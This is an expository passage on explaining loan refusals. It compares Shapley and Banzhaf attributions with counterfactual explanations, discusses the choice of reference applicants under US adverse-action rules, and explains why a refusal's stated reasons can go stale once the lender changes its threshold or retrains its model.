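Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed the calculation in the right-hand column as a measure of power in legislatures and committees. Members have votes, and a motion passes when the votes in favour reach a quota. If members vote in favour one at a time, in random order, a member's power is the probability that their votes bring the total to the quota. In the loan example, utilisation has 3 votes, history 2 and inquiries 1. The threshold is the quota, and the motion is to refuse the applicant.

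A voter's power can differ a good deal from their share of the votes. In a company with 1,000 voting shares, one owner with 400 of them and 600 owners with one each, the large owner has 40 per cent of the votes but about two thirds of the power. Shapley and Shubik worried that the mathematics of a voting system could hide a bias its designers had not intended. Points and power also differ in the lender's rule, where history carries twice as many points as inquiries but has no more power at a threshold of 4.

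*Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices* (2017) suggests removing powerless features. At a threshold of 5, the lender could stop collecting data on inquiries without changing any applicant's decision, although many scores would change. In the paper's experiment, however, the power indices were almost the same as the average gradients, so power and weight don't always diverge in practice.

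The Banzhaf index in that title is an alternative to Shapley and Shubik's. It gives equal weight to every set of other members, whereas theirs gives equal weight to every order. At a threshold of 4 it gives utilisation 3/4 and the other two features 1/4 each. These values add up to 1.25, so they aren't shares of the refusal. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other indices as tools for explaining models, and describes the choice between them as understudied. The simplest index measures the effect of removing one feature while the rest stay in place. Here it gives 1 to utilisation and 0 to the others.

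Naudot and colleagues also define a version that measures how much one more feature changes the result on average, regardless of which feature it is. At a threshold of 4, a single mark never leads to a refusal, but two of the three possible pairs do, so the first mark gets 0, the second 2/3 and the third 1/3. This would suit a lender who wanted to know how many marks it usually takes to refuse someone.

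### What would have changed the decision

A refused applicant may be less interested in shares than in what would have got her the loan. A *counterfactual explanation* gives her that. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define it as a set of features with two properties, building on work by Martens and Provost on classifying documents. Resetting all the features in the set to their reference values changes the decision, and resetting only some of them does not. If $x^{(E)}$ is the applicant's record after the features in $E$ have been reset, the conditions are

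$$D(x^{(E)}) \ne D(x) \quad\text{and}\quad D(x^{(E')}) = D(x)\ \text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

At a threshold of 4, the applicant has two counterfactual explanations. Clearing the utilisation mark alone lowers her score to 3, and the lender accepts her. Clearing the history mark leaves her at 4 and clearing the inquiries leaves her at 5, so neither is enough alone. Clearing both also brings her to 3. The explanations are therefore "high utilisation" and "short history together with recent inquiries". Utilisation together with history doesn't qualify, because clearing utilisation alone is enough.

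Anyone who can run the lender's software can check these claims by changing the inputs. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call the explanations causal for this reason, but only in the sense that the inputs cause the system's decision. The explanations don't show whether high utilisation causes people to default.

Another common definition looks for the smallest change in the values themselves. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the usual formula,

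$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the output that the person wants, $d$ measures how costly it is to move from $x$ to $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the lender gave 3 points for utilisation of 100 per cent and proportionally fewer for less. An applicant at 100 per cent with the other two marks would need to get below 33 per cent, which is more useful to know than that her utilisation was high.

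Each row of this table pairs two thresholds at which the refusal has identical Shapley values. Listing the counterfactual explanations at each threshold shows how much information those values lose.

| Thresholds | Shapley values of the refusal | What would reverse it at the higher threshold | What would reverse it at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Clearing any one mark | Clearing all three |
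| 5 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Clearing utilisation, or clearing history | Clearing utilisation and history |
| 4 and 3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Clearing utilisation, or clearing history and inquiries | Clearing utilisation and history, or utilisation and inquiries |

The ties occur because the Shapley value averages over all orders of entry. If a feature brings the total to 4 in one order, it brings the total to 3 in the reverse order, because the features that came after it now come before it. Any two thresholds that add up to 7 therefore give the same result, so an applicant who could get the loan by fixing either of two problems receives the same numbers as one who must fix both.

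At a threshold of 4, utilisation together with either of the other marks is enough for a refusal, whatever the value of the remaining feature. These two pairs are also the counterfactual explanations at a threshold of 3. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts attributions with methods that find sets of features sufficient to change an output or to preserve it. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) considers voting-power indices as a basis for measuring importance, and reviews earlier measures based on sets that preserve the output.

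Some single-number measures avoid these ties. In its simplest form, a feature's *responsibility* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest counterfactual explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does. At a threshold of 4, utilisation gets 1 and the others get 1/2. At 3, all three get 1/2, because no single change would be enough. The six thresholds produce six different lists, although the list at 3 doesn't show that the applicant can't reverse the refusal without clearing her utilisation. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compares a score of this kind with Shapley values and holds that only the responsibility score has a causal meaning.

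### Three rules with the same weights

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use three small rules to argue against explaining decisions with attributions. Each rule takes three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the case at hand and 0 in the reference. The decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1.

| Score | Shapley values of the score | Shapley values of the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
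|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$ | 6, 6, 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together |
| $A_1A_2$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | $A_1$; $A_2$ |
| $(A_1 + A_2)(1 - A_3) + A_1A_2(3A_3 - 2)$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | $A_1$; $A_2$; $A_3$ |

In the top row the score is 22, and $A_3$ gets the largest share of it. Yet $A_3$ can't affect the decision, because it adds points only if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. Suppose $A_1$ is a bankruptcy, $A_2$ a debt in default and $A_3$ a large loan amount. A large loan makes a bankruptcy look much worse, but this lender refuses every bankrupt applicant. Telling the applicant that the loan amount was the main factor would be correct about the score, but it would lead her to ask for a smaller loan, which the lender would also refuse.

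An analyst can avoid that mistake by attributing the decision instead, which gives $A_3$ zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept this but point out that the top and middle rules get exactly the same weights. Either feature is enough for a yes under the top rule, so someone who wants to reverse the decision must remove both. The middle rule requires both features, so removing one is enough. This is the same tie as between thresholds of 2 and 5, and it can arise with ordinary models.

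Under the bottom rule, removing $A_3$ alone changes the decision from yes to no, yet its weight is zero. When the features enter one by one, $A_3$ turns a no into a yes in two of the six orders and a yes into a no in two others, so its credits cancel. That can't happen in a voting game, where by definition an extra member never turns a win into a loss. If a lender's model is built so that an adverse mark never lowers the risk score, a zero weight for the refusal means that the feature could not have changed the refusal. The objection to zero weights therefore applies only to models with interactions that change a feature's direction, while the objection about "either" and "both" applies to almost any model.

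### The LendingClub refusals

Like Chen and colleagues, Fernández-Loría and colleagues then used data on real loans from LendingClub. They took 71,938 three-year loans with an interest rate of 13 per cent and trained a logistic regression on 70 per cent of them to predict default from twelve features, such as the loan amount, annual income and length of credit history. They then simulated a lender that refuses any of the remaining borrowers whose estimated default risk is above 23 per cent. They calculated SHAP values for this decision rather than for the risk, and reset features to their averages.

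The paper examines four refusals in detail, and SHAP ranked the loan amount first in all of them. For one borrower, who had asked for $28,000, six different sets of changes (counterfactual explanations) would each have reversed the refusal. Reducing the loan to the average amount, about $16,000 lower, was enough on its own. The other five combined a higher income with something else, such as a longer credit history. Another of the four borrowers had the same top-ranked features but fifteen counterfactual explanations, and the only one the two borrowers shared was a lower loan amount.

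Fernández-Loría and colleagues used the borrower with fifteen explanations to test the effect of the threshold. They allowed only the loan amount and income to change, because a customer can ask for less money or report additional income. SHAP gave each feature a weight of 0.5, and changing either one would have reversed the refusal. They then lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, to 20.5 per cent. The borrower now had to change both features to reverse the refusal, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

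The two features are interchangeable in the decision at either threshold, so SHAP had to give each a weight of 0.5. Symmetry makes the weights equal, and efficiency makes them add up to 1. The test confirms on a real record what the small rules establish by arithmetic, but it covered only four refusals, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The counterfactual explanations also have flaws. With a fixed interest rate and term, the loan amount determines the monthly instalment, so resetting only the amount describes a loan that can't exist. The model also takes the upper and lower ends of the borrower's FICO (a standard US credit score) range as separate inputs, so "low income and a low upper end" and "low income and a low lower end" count as two explanations of one refusal. Resetting each pair of columns together would fix both problems. The explanations also depend on the values to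 which features are reset, and an average borrower is only one possible comparison.

A second case study tests the methods on a large number of features. A hypothetical advertiser wants to reach people over 50 and uses a model that scores people by which of 10,822 Facebook pages they have liked. It targets the 1 per cent with the highest scores, meaning anyone above 41.1 per cent. One user, aged 34, scored 42 per cent. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP five times on this user and got five different lists of the three most important pages. Only Paul McCartney's page was on all of them. Finding counterfactual explanations took a tenth of a second. Removing any one of five pages would have put the user below the threshold, which is unsurprising given that the score was less than a point above it.

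SHAP's lists stabilized when the researchers drew eight times as many samples, so more computing time can fix the instability. It would not help with the tie at 0.5.

### When the score is what matters

Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that score attributions were not designed to explain decisions. Score attributions are still useful, and they suit some purposes better than decision attributions do.

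One purpose is to show how far an applicant is from the threshold. In the lender's original rule, the points add up, so anyone who knows the score, the threshold and the list of 3, 2 and 1 can work out every counterfactual explanation by subtraction. Taking 3 from 6 leaves 3, which is below the threshold of 4, while taking 2 leaves 4, which is not. An applicant would learn more from a letter with these numbers than from the refusal's Shapley values, and she could reuse it if the lender changed its threshold. The subtraction relies on an additive model and on a reference that is a single record without any marks. In the rule with attributions of 6, 6 and 10, subtracting the contributions of $A_1$ and $A_2$ from 22 leaves 10, a clear yes, but the actual score without them is 0.

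A lender's decision to refuse someone depends on what it stands to earn as well as on the risk of default. Suppose one applicant for a one-year loan of 100 has a default risk of 15 per cent and would pay 30 in interest, while another has a risk of 8 per cent and would pay 6. If the lender loses the full 100 in a default, it can expect to earn 10.5 from the riskier applicant and to lose about 2.5 on the safer one. A lender that uses expected profit to set prices or rank customers therefore needs an attribution of that profit.

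An attribution does have to be of the number that the decision is based on. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also simulated a charity that multiplies two models' outputs, the probability that a household donates and the size of its donation, and writes to the top 5 per cent of households. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size, yet it was part of all six counterfactual explanations for the charity's decision to write. They treat this as a failure of attribution, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the attribution is of one model's output and the decision is based on two. An attribution of the expected donation, the product of the two outputs, would at least apply to the number that the charity uses to rank households.

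Counterfactual explanations are also harder to present, because a refusal can have many of them and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a preference order can pick out the most relevant one. That is true, but somebody has to choose the order, and a lender could choose one that favours the least embarrassing explanation.

### Putting numbers on a counterfactual

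Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by starting with a counterfactual explanation and measuring how much each change in it contributes. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, call their version CounterShapley. The players are the feature changes in the explanation, and the gain is the change in the score. The values therefore add up to the difference between the score of the refused record and the score of the altered one:

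$$\sum_{i \in E} \varphi_i = f(x^{(E)}) - f(x)$$

In one example, a model rejects a credit card application from a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 because the score of 0.2 is below the approval threshold of 0.5. If the applicant were 28 with a salary of $4,000, the score would be 0.95. Salary accounts for 53.3 per cent of the increase and age for 46.7 per cent.

Applied to the lender's refusal at a threshold of 4, the method attributes the whole change in score to utilisation in one explanation. In the other, it attributes two thirds of the fall from 6 to 3 to history and one third to inquiries. Attributing the decision instead of the score would be pointless. By definition, no part of a counterfactual explanation changes the decision without the rest, so every feature in it would get an equal share. The percentages therefore describe the fall in points. If the applicant clears only her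 history, her score falls by two of the three points, to 4, and the lender still refuses her.

Meulemeester and colleagues recommend SHAP for someone who wants to know how every feature influences the score, and their own method, CounterShapley, for someone who already has a counterfactual explanation. CounterShapley needs fewer calculations, because it considers only the features that change, and it produces shorter lists. On a small decision tree that used three features, SHAP gave all three a value in every case, while CounterShapley included them in 44, 20 and 44 per cent of cases respectively. A study in which consumers preferred feature importance to counterfactual explanations partly motivated their work. They suspect consumers had this preference because the counterfactual explanations lacked charts.

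CounterShapley splits any effect that requires two changes equally between them. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object that one feature may contribute more to the effect than the other. They divide each change into small steps and treat the steps as the players in the Shapley calculation. If part of the improvement in a score is $a \times b^2$, and both $a$ and $b$ move from 0 to 1, the equal split gives each of them 1/2. With very small steps, $a$ gets 1/3 and $b$ gets 2/3, the same as integrated gradients. On a data set of German loan applicants, using small steps instead of the equal split changed the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases.

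The new split is better only if in-between values make sense. An applicant's income can rise gradually, but she either has a checking account or doesn't. For yes-or-no features like the account, Belahcen and Mussard replace the in-between outputs with a weighted average of the model's outputs at the two real values. If both features are yes-or-no, the method goes back to splitting the effect equally. Using small steps also treats the changes as happening in parallel, but a borrower might open an account this week and spend years repairing her credit history.

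## Reasons for refusal and the choice of comparison applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must either give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Congress added this duty, which also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit, to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. The lender might cite high card utilisation or a short credit history, so it needs a method for choosing which features to include.

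### What a refusal letter must contain

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write that lenders' duty to give reasons for refusal is meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. It is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

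The first purpose works only if the reasons are true of the lender's own decision. The commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. This rules out using conditional attribution to find the reasons, because it can attribute importance to a feature that the lender never scored.

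The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter can therefore leave out the size of each contribution, so the applicant learns from the attribution only which features ranked highest.

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB stated that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) dealt with the bureau's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the bureau accepted reasons from the checklist only if they were specific and the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025. The duty didn't change, because it comes from the statute and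 the regulation, and the official commentary also remains in place.

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule amending Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule removes all references to an "effects test", under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its results. The rule also narrows what counts as discouraging applicants and puts new limits on special purpose credit programmes. Its stated effective date was 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed jointly with three other organisations, challenges the rule in court. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left in place both the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

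### Two comparison groups

Paragraph 9(b)(2)-5 of the commentary gives two example methods for choosing reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of a group, which is applicants at or slightly above the passing score in the first method and all applicants in the second. Lenders may use other methods, but they have an incentive to stay close to the examples because a lender that complies with the commentary in good faith has legal protection under the Act (CFPB 2014, introduction).

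The applicant with high utilisation, a short history and recent inquiries scores 6, and the threshold is 4. The lender's points measure risk, so she falls short on a factor when she has more points for it than the group's average. As before, 40 per cent of all applicants have high utilisation, 30 per cent have a short history and 20 per cent have recent inquiries. For the first method, the lender needs the people who only just passed, those who scored 3. They have either high utilisation alone or both of the other marks. If the three marks are independent, 86 per cent of them have high utilisation alone.

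| Comparison group | Group's average score | Utilisation | History | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| All applicants | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Utilisation ranks first among the reasons for her refusal when the lender compares her with all applicants, and last when it compares her with those who only just passed. Most people in the second group also have high utilisation, so it does little to set her apart.

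Each number in the table is a coefficient times the applicant's distance from the group's mean. For a model that adds up points, the commentary's methods are therefore interventional attributions that differ only in their reference group. Comparing her with people who only just passed explains why she failed when they didn't, whereas comparing her with all applicants explains how she is worse than a typical applicant, who may or may not have got a loan.

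That second question can lead to a poor explanation of a refusal. If nine in ten applicants had high utilisation, it would contribute only 0.3 for this applicant and rank last, yet clearing it is the only single change that would get her the loan. The first method also ranks history first in the table, but clearing that mark would not reverse the refusal unless she cleared the inquiries too.

### Baseline Shapley values

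The commentary's methods suit a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. If a model adds extra points when high utilisation and recent inquiries occur together, neither factor has its own score for the lender to compare with an average. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues propose a method for such models that uses *baseline Shapley* values, Sundararajan and Najmi's name for Shapley values calculated against a single reference record. Wells Fargo, the US bank where they worked, later filed a patent application for the method.

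1. Convert the model's estimated probability of default into log-odds, written $f(x)$. The lender refuses the applicant if the probability is above the threshold.
2. Choose a reference record $x^A$ that the lender would accept.
3. Run the model on every record that takes some features from the refused application $x^D$ and the rest from $x^A$, and calculate each feature's Shapley value for the gap $f(x^D) - f(x^A)$.
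4. Give the features with the largest contributions as the reasons.

If the model contains a product term $b\,x_1x_2$, the first feature's share of it is

$$b\,(x_1^D - x_1^A)\,\frac{x_2^D + x_2^A}{2}$$

The reference appears twice in this expression. Its first feature sets the distance from the applicant, and its second feature changes how much each unit of that distance counts. For example, if $b$ is 2 and both features are 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference, the first feature gets an attribution of 1. If the reference's second feature were 1, the first feature would get 2.

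Nair and colleagues discuss several references without settling on one. They say it is common to use the best values of each feature, or values close to them, but consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The most favourable reference for the applicant would be the nearest point on the boundary between refusal and acceptance, since it shows the smallest changes she would have to make. However, that boundary is an estimate, and a reference that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Another option is to find the nearest point by varying only the features she can change.

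The contributions add up to the gap in log-odds whichever of these references the lender chooses, so a correct sum isn't evidence that the choice was sensible. Nair and colleagues' example illustrates why that matters. They simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers with ten features, and trained a neural network constrained so that, for instance, more overdue accounts could never lower the estimated risk. The threshold was a 25 per cent probability of default. Their reference had a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, on every feature, and its estimated risk was 1.6 per cent.

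One refused applicant had an estimated risk of 29.4 per cent. Her log-odds were 3.24 above the reference. Credit age (the time since her first credit product) accounted for 59.5 per cent of that gap and inquiries in the past twelve months for 31.2 per cent, so Nair and colleagues give those two features as the reasons. But the threshold, a 25 per cent risk, is −1.10 in log-odds and the applicant was at −0.88, so she missed it by only 0.22. The other 93 per cent of the gap is the difference between someone who only just passes and the reference, an unusually safe customer. The percentages therefore mostly explain why she is riskier than that customer, rather than why she was refused.

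Inquiries alone contributed 1.01. If their effect on her own record was anywhere near that average, resetting either them or her credit age would have been more than enough to get her accepted. A second applicant, with an estimated risk of 85.8 per cent, was much further over the threshold, which lay about halfway between him and the reference.

Nair and colleagues also want lenders to restrict the models themselves. A model in which an extra late payment lowers the risk would produce reasons that make no sense. They object to models whose output jumps, as in decision trees, because two nearly identical people on either side of a jump can get different decisions. Comparing an applicant with someone very close to her then doesn't produce a small gap, and the lender would struggle to justify the difference.

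### Late payments or card credit

Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov use real applicants as references instead of a made-up one. In their simulated credit files, the lender refuses the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants and compares each refused applicant with 50 *passing references*, people whose scores were at the threshold or within 0.3 log-odds below it. They tried two ways of choosing the 50: at random from that range, or by similarity to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees sorted the two records into the same final group.

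One applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and used 53 per cent of her card limit. The table gives the log-odds contributions of three of the six blocks.

| | Refused applicant | 50 random passing references | 50 most similar passing references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 53% | 53% on average | 27% on average |
| Accounts at least 30 days overdue | One | 54% have at least one | All have at least one |
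| Contribution of late payments | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of the age of the credit file | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Against the random references, late payments are the main reason for refusal, and card credit slightly favours her. Against the similar ones, card credit is the main reason. The total gap hardly changes because both groups scored just inside the threshold. The reasons change because people with late payments like hers could have passed only by being better in some other respect, and these applicants used about half as much of their card limits as she did. Matching references on one weakness therefore shifts the gap to other features.

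It is also strange that the age of her file counts against her, and ranks second, when she is compared with the random references, since her oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov trace this to an interaction they built into the simulation, in which a younger file lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit limit. They don't claim that this holds for real borrowers. Still, if a real model had learned such a rule, the procedure would list the age of the file as a reason for refusing someone with a very long credit history.

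Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because her reasons changed so much. Across all the simulated refusals, switching from random to similar references changed the leading block for 32 per cent of applicants, and for 11 per cent it moved from late payments to card credit. Other choices mattered less. With the same references, the fitted model and the true risk, which they knew for each simulated applicant, gave the same leading block in 93 per cent of cases. Fitting the model with different software left the leading reason unchanged in at least 94 per cent of cases, though between 13 and 22 per cent of the original references would no longer have passed.

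Sudjianto and Burakov ran a test on 9,443 real records of home equity credit lines. Only 45 to 76 people fell in the range just below the threshold for refusal, depending on how they split the data, and they compared each refused applicant with 30 of these people. A small lender might not have enough people who only just passed to find ones who also resemble the refused applicant.

The results don't establish which group a lender should use. The commentary's first method uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score and doesn't require them to resemble the refused applicant, so the random references are closer to this method. References similar to the applicant may be more useful to someone who can't undo a late payment but can pay down a credit card.

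### Evidence about default

Sudjianto and Burakov set these reasons apart from *conditional weight of evidence*, their measure of how much a block adds to the odds of default once the lender knows the rest of the record:

$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x_{-j})$$

where $x_{-j}$ is the record without block $j$, and logit is the conversion from a probability to log-odds. Suppose that 10 per cent of people with the same late payments, file age and so on as the applicant default. Among those who also have the same card balance and limit as she does, 20 per cent default. The odds of default have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81. Card credit therefore provides 0.81 units of evidence.

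This calculation uses no threshold and no passing applicants. For the applicant with the overdue account, the evidence was 1.05 from card credit and 2.01 from late payments, whichever references the lender chose. Late payments are the stronger sign that she will default, even when card credit accounts for more of the gap between her and people who passed. Sudjianto and Burakov say explicitly that conditional evidence is not a reason for the refusal, because the reasons have to explain a difference in scores. Conditional evidence doesn't answer the debt adviser's question either, because the rise from 10 to 20 per cent compares two groups of people and does not mean that paying off the balance would halve someone's risk.

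Conditional evidence also depends on a comparison group, though a less visible one. Lenders usually know whether people repaid only if they lent to them. In the simulation, an earlier lending policy had accepted 69 per cent of applicants, based partly on their card use and late payments. When Sudjianto and Burakov used the accepted applicants as the comparison group instead of all applicants, the refused applicants' evidence from card credit rose by an average of 0.54, and that from late payments by 0.74. The earlier policy had already turned away many people with high card use, so the accepted customers who otherwise resembled a refused applicant tended to be safer, and the refused applicant's card use stood out more. The earlier policy ignored the age of the file, and the evidence from it didn't change.

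### Loan amount or income

The reasons changed in a similar way for the four LendingClub refusals that Fernández-Loría and colleagues examined. With averages as the fill-in values, SHAP had ranked the loan amount first in all four. The researchers then fitted linear regressions to the applicants the lender would accept, predicting each feature from the other eleven, and used the predictions as fill-in values. Each borrower's income, for example, was then compared with that of accepted applicants whose other features were similar.

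| Borrower | Loan amount compared with average | Loan amount compared with prediction | Income compared with average | Income compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$16,122 | +$123 | −$9,065 | −$32,568 |
| 2 | +$15,722 | +$79 | −$9,065 | −$85,302 |
| 3 | +$6,672 | −$13 | −$27,065 | −$29,903 |
| 4 | +$12,372 | +$1 | −$15,065 | −$32,926 |

Under the new rule, the counterfactual explanations no longer included the loan amount. Raising income to the predicted level was enough to reverse each refusal, and for three of the four borrowers it was the only explanation.

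Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that the loan amounts were fairly common among similar applicants. But the regression could use the monthly instalment, which determines the loan amount because these loans share a rate and a term, so it could predict even a very unusual loan amount almost perfectly. Similarly, the two ends of the borrower's FICO range predicted each other, and both differences fell to zero. The experiment does show that the fill-in rule can change the reason, but it isn't good evidence that income was the better reason, because the rule would have made almost any loan amount look normal.

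Borrowers 1 and 2 had the same income, but Borrower 2 fell short of the predicted income by over $50,000 more. Borrower 2 had 29 more open credit lines than average and a larger card balance, and accepted applicants with accounts like those presumably earned far more. A letter telling this borrower that $85,302 more income would have been enough would be accurate about the simulated lender but of little practical use.

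Even so, Fernández-Loría and colleagues have a reasonable case for choosing the fill-in rule by audience. They suggest that filling in averages may suit an investor who wants to know why not to fund a loan. But a 20-year-old who wants to borrow for tuition has a short credit history because she is young, so a comparison with other student borrowers would be more informative to her.

Such matching can go so far that the letter leaves out a principal reason, which the commentary forbids. If the lender compares the student only with people whose histories are as short as hers, the attribution for history will be zero, even if the model added points for it and those points caused the refusal. A lender could hide almost any factor by choosing references who share it.

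### What the law settles

Shanklin and colleagues ask how far the law's wording and purposes determine which reasons a lender should give. Their paper is mainly about competing tests of whether an explanation is faithful to a model, with the Wells Fargo procedure as a case study. They rewrite the procedure as a score for whole letters. Among letters with the same number of reasons, the highest score goes to the one whose reasons have the largest average contribution. They then examine two of the choices behind that score, the reference and the treatment of interactions.

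The rules on refusal letters favour a reference close to the standard for approval. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of accepting her, and the commentary's first method compares her with people who only just passed. The educational purpose also supports a close reference, because an applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with someone far inside the accepted range doesn't tell her that. This is an objection to the reference in Nair and colleagues' example, which has a risk of 1.6 per cent, but not to their procedure, which allows other references.

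The argument is persuasive as a reading of the law's purpose, although the commentary also lists comparison with all applicants as acceptable. The argument also doesn't fully settle which applicant to use for comparison, since different people can be the same distance from the threshold. If our refused applicant is compared with someone who scored 3 because of high utilisation alone, history gets 2 points, inquiries 1 and utilisation none. If she is compared with someone who scored 3 because of a short history and recent inquiries, utilisation gets all 3 points. Both comparisons use the standard for approval, but they produce entirely different reasons for the refusal.

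Shanklin and colleagues find that the law gives little guidance on interactions. In their example with four factors, a short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, independently of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
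| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by more than correcting late payments. If the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the threshold, one of those two corrections would have been enough by itself to reach the threshold, while correcting late payments or inquiries alone would not. If the credit agency had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

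The Shapley value sensibly splits the 4 points to avoid counting the same effect twice. That supports using it to choose reasons only if "principal" means having the largest share of the gap in scores, and Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that requires this reading. The rules require the actual reasons but don't explain how to rank factors that act together. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would better serve the purpose of helping applicants correct errors.

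But a lender can't just rank factors by the effect of correcting each one separately. Suppose the 4 points applied if *either* the history was short *or* utilisation was high, and the applicant had both. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so this ranking would give both factors zero, and the letter would omit the largest penalty on her record. The Shapley value would still give each factor 2, and late payments and inquiries would again come first.

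## Thresholds that move

A refusal letter explains a decision made with the model and threshold in use that day, and either can change before the applicant reapplies. Suppose the applicant with 6 points responds to her letter by spending six months paying down her cards, which lowers her score to 3. That score would have got her the loan in March, when the lender refused scores of 4 or more. By September, though, the lender has less money to lend and has lowered its threshold to 3, so it refuses her again. Retraining the model can have the same effect even if the threshold stays at 4. If the lender refits its points to newer data and now gives 2 for high utilisation and 3 for a short history, she scores 4 after paying off the cards and is still refused.

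Neither change makes the March letter false. High utilisation did count against her in March, and clearing it would have reversed that refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, distinguish understanding why a decision was made from knowing how to reverse it, and note that advice on reversing it assumes the same model, other things being equal. The advice can therefore go out of date, while the reason for the original decision stays the same. In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old mainly because the model gives most weight to how close the applicant is to retirement. Advice to cut debt by $50,000 and earn $20,000 more a year might get the applicant the loan, but it conceals the main reason, which the applicant can do nothing about.

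### Four assumptions behind a short list of features

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that explanations that pick out a few features and omit the rest are useful only if four assumptions hold. A change in a feature must clearly correspond to an action in the real world. The training data alone must show how to compare changes in different features. The features must matter only to the decision at hand. The model must be "stable over time, monotonic, and limited to binary outcomes".

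The first three fail in everyday cases. A borrower who follows advice to earn more may change jobs, which resets her length of employment, and the lender may refuse her for that instead. One lender's data might equate an extra year in the same job with $5,000 of additional income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two could recommend different changes to the same person. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one just because a lender prefers long employment.

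The fourth assumption combines three properties. One is that the model is *stable*, meaning that the lender doesn't change it between the refusal and the next application. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain credit models, perhaps because of a recession or because many borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations.

In a *monotonic* model, moving a feature in the recommended direction consistently improves the applicant's chances. A model without this property might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. Someone who follows advice to stay longer could then overshoot, and someone who gets only part of the way towards a recommended value could end up worse off. A letter that lists only "length of employment" doesn't show which direction would help. Lenders can make a model monotonic when they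 build it, as the Wells Fargo researchers did by constraining their neural network. Stability is harder to guarantee because lenders don't control the economy or the other applicants.

In a binary decision, the lender only accepts or refuses, but most lenders also set an interest rate. Advice on how to get an expensive loan is of little use to a borrower who would take only a cheap one, and she may not know that the advice is for a particular rate. Barocas and colleagues warn that the lender could choose the rate most profitable for itself.

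### The 101st applicant

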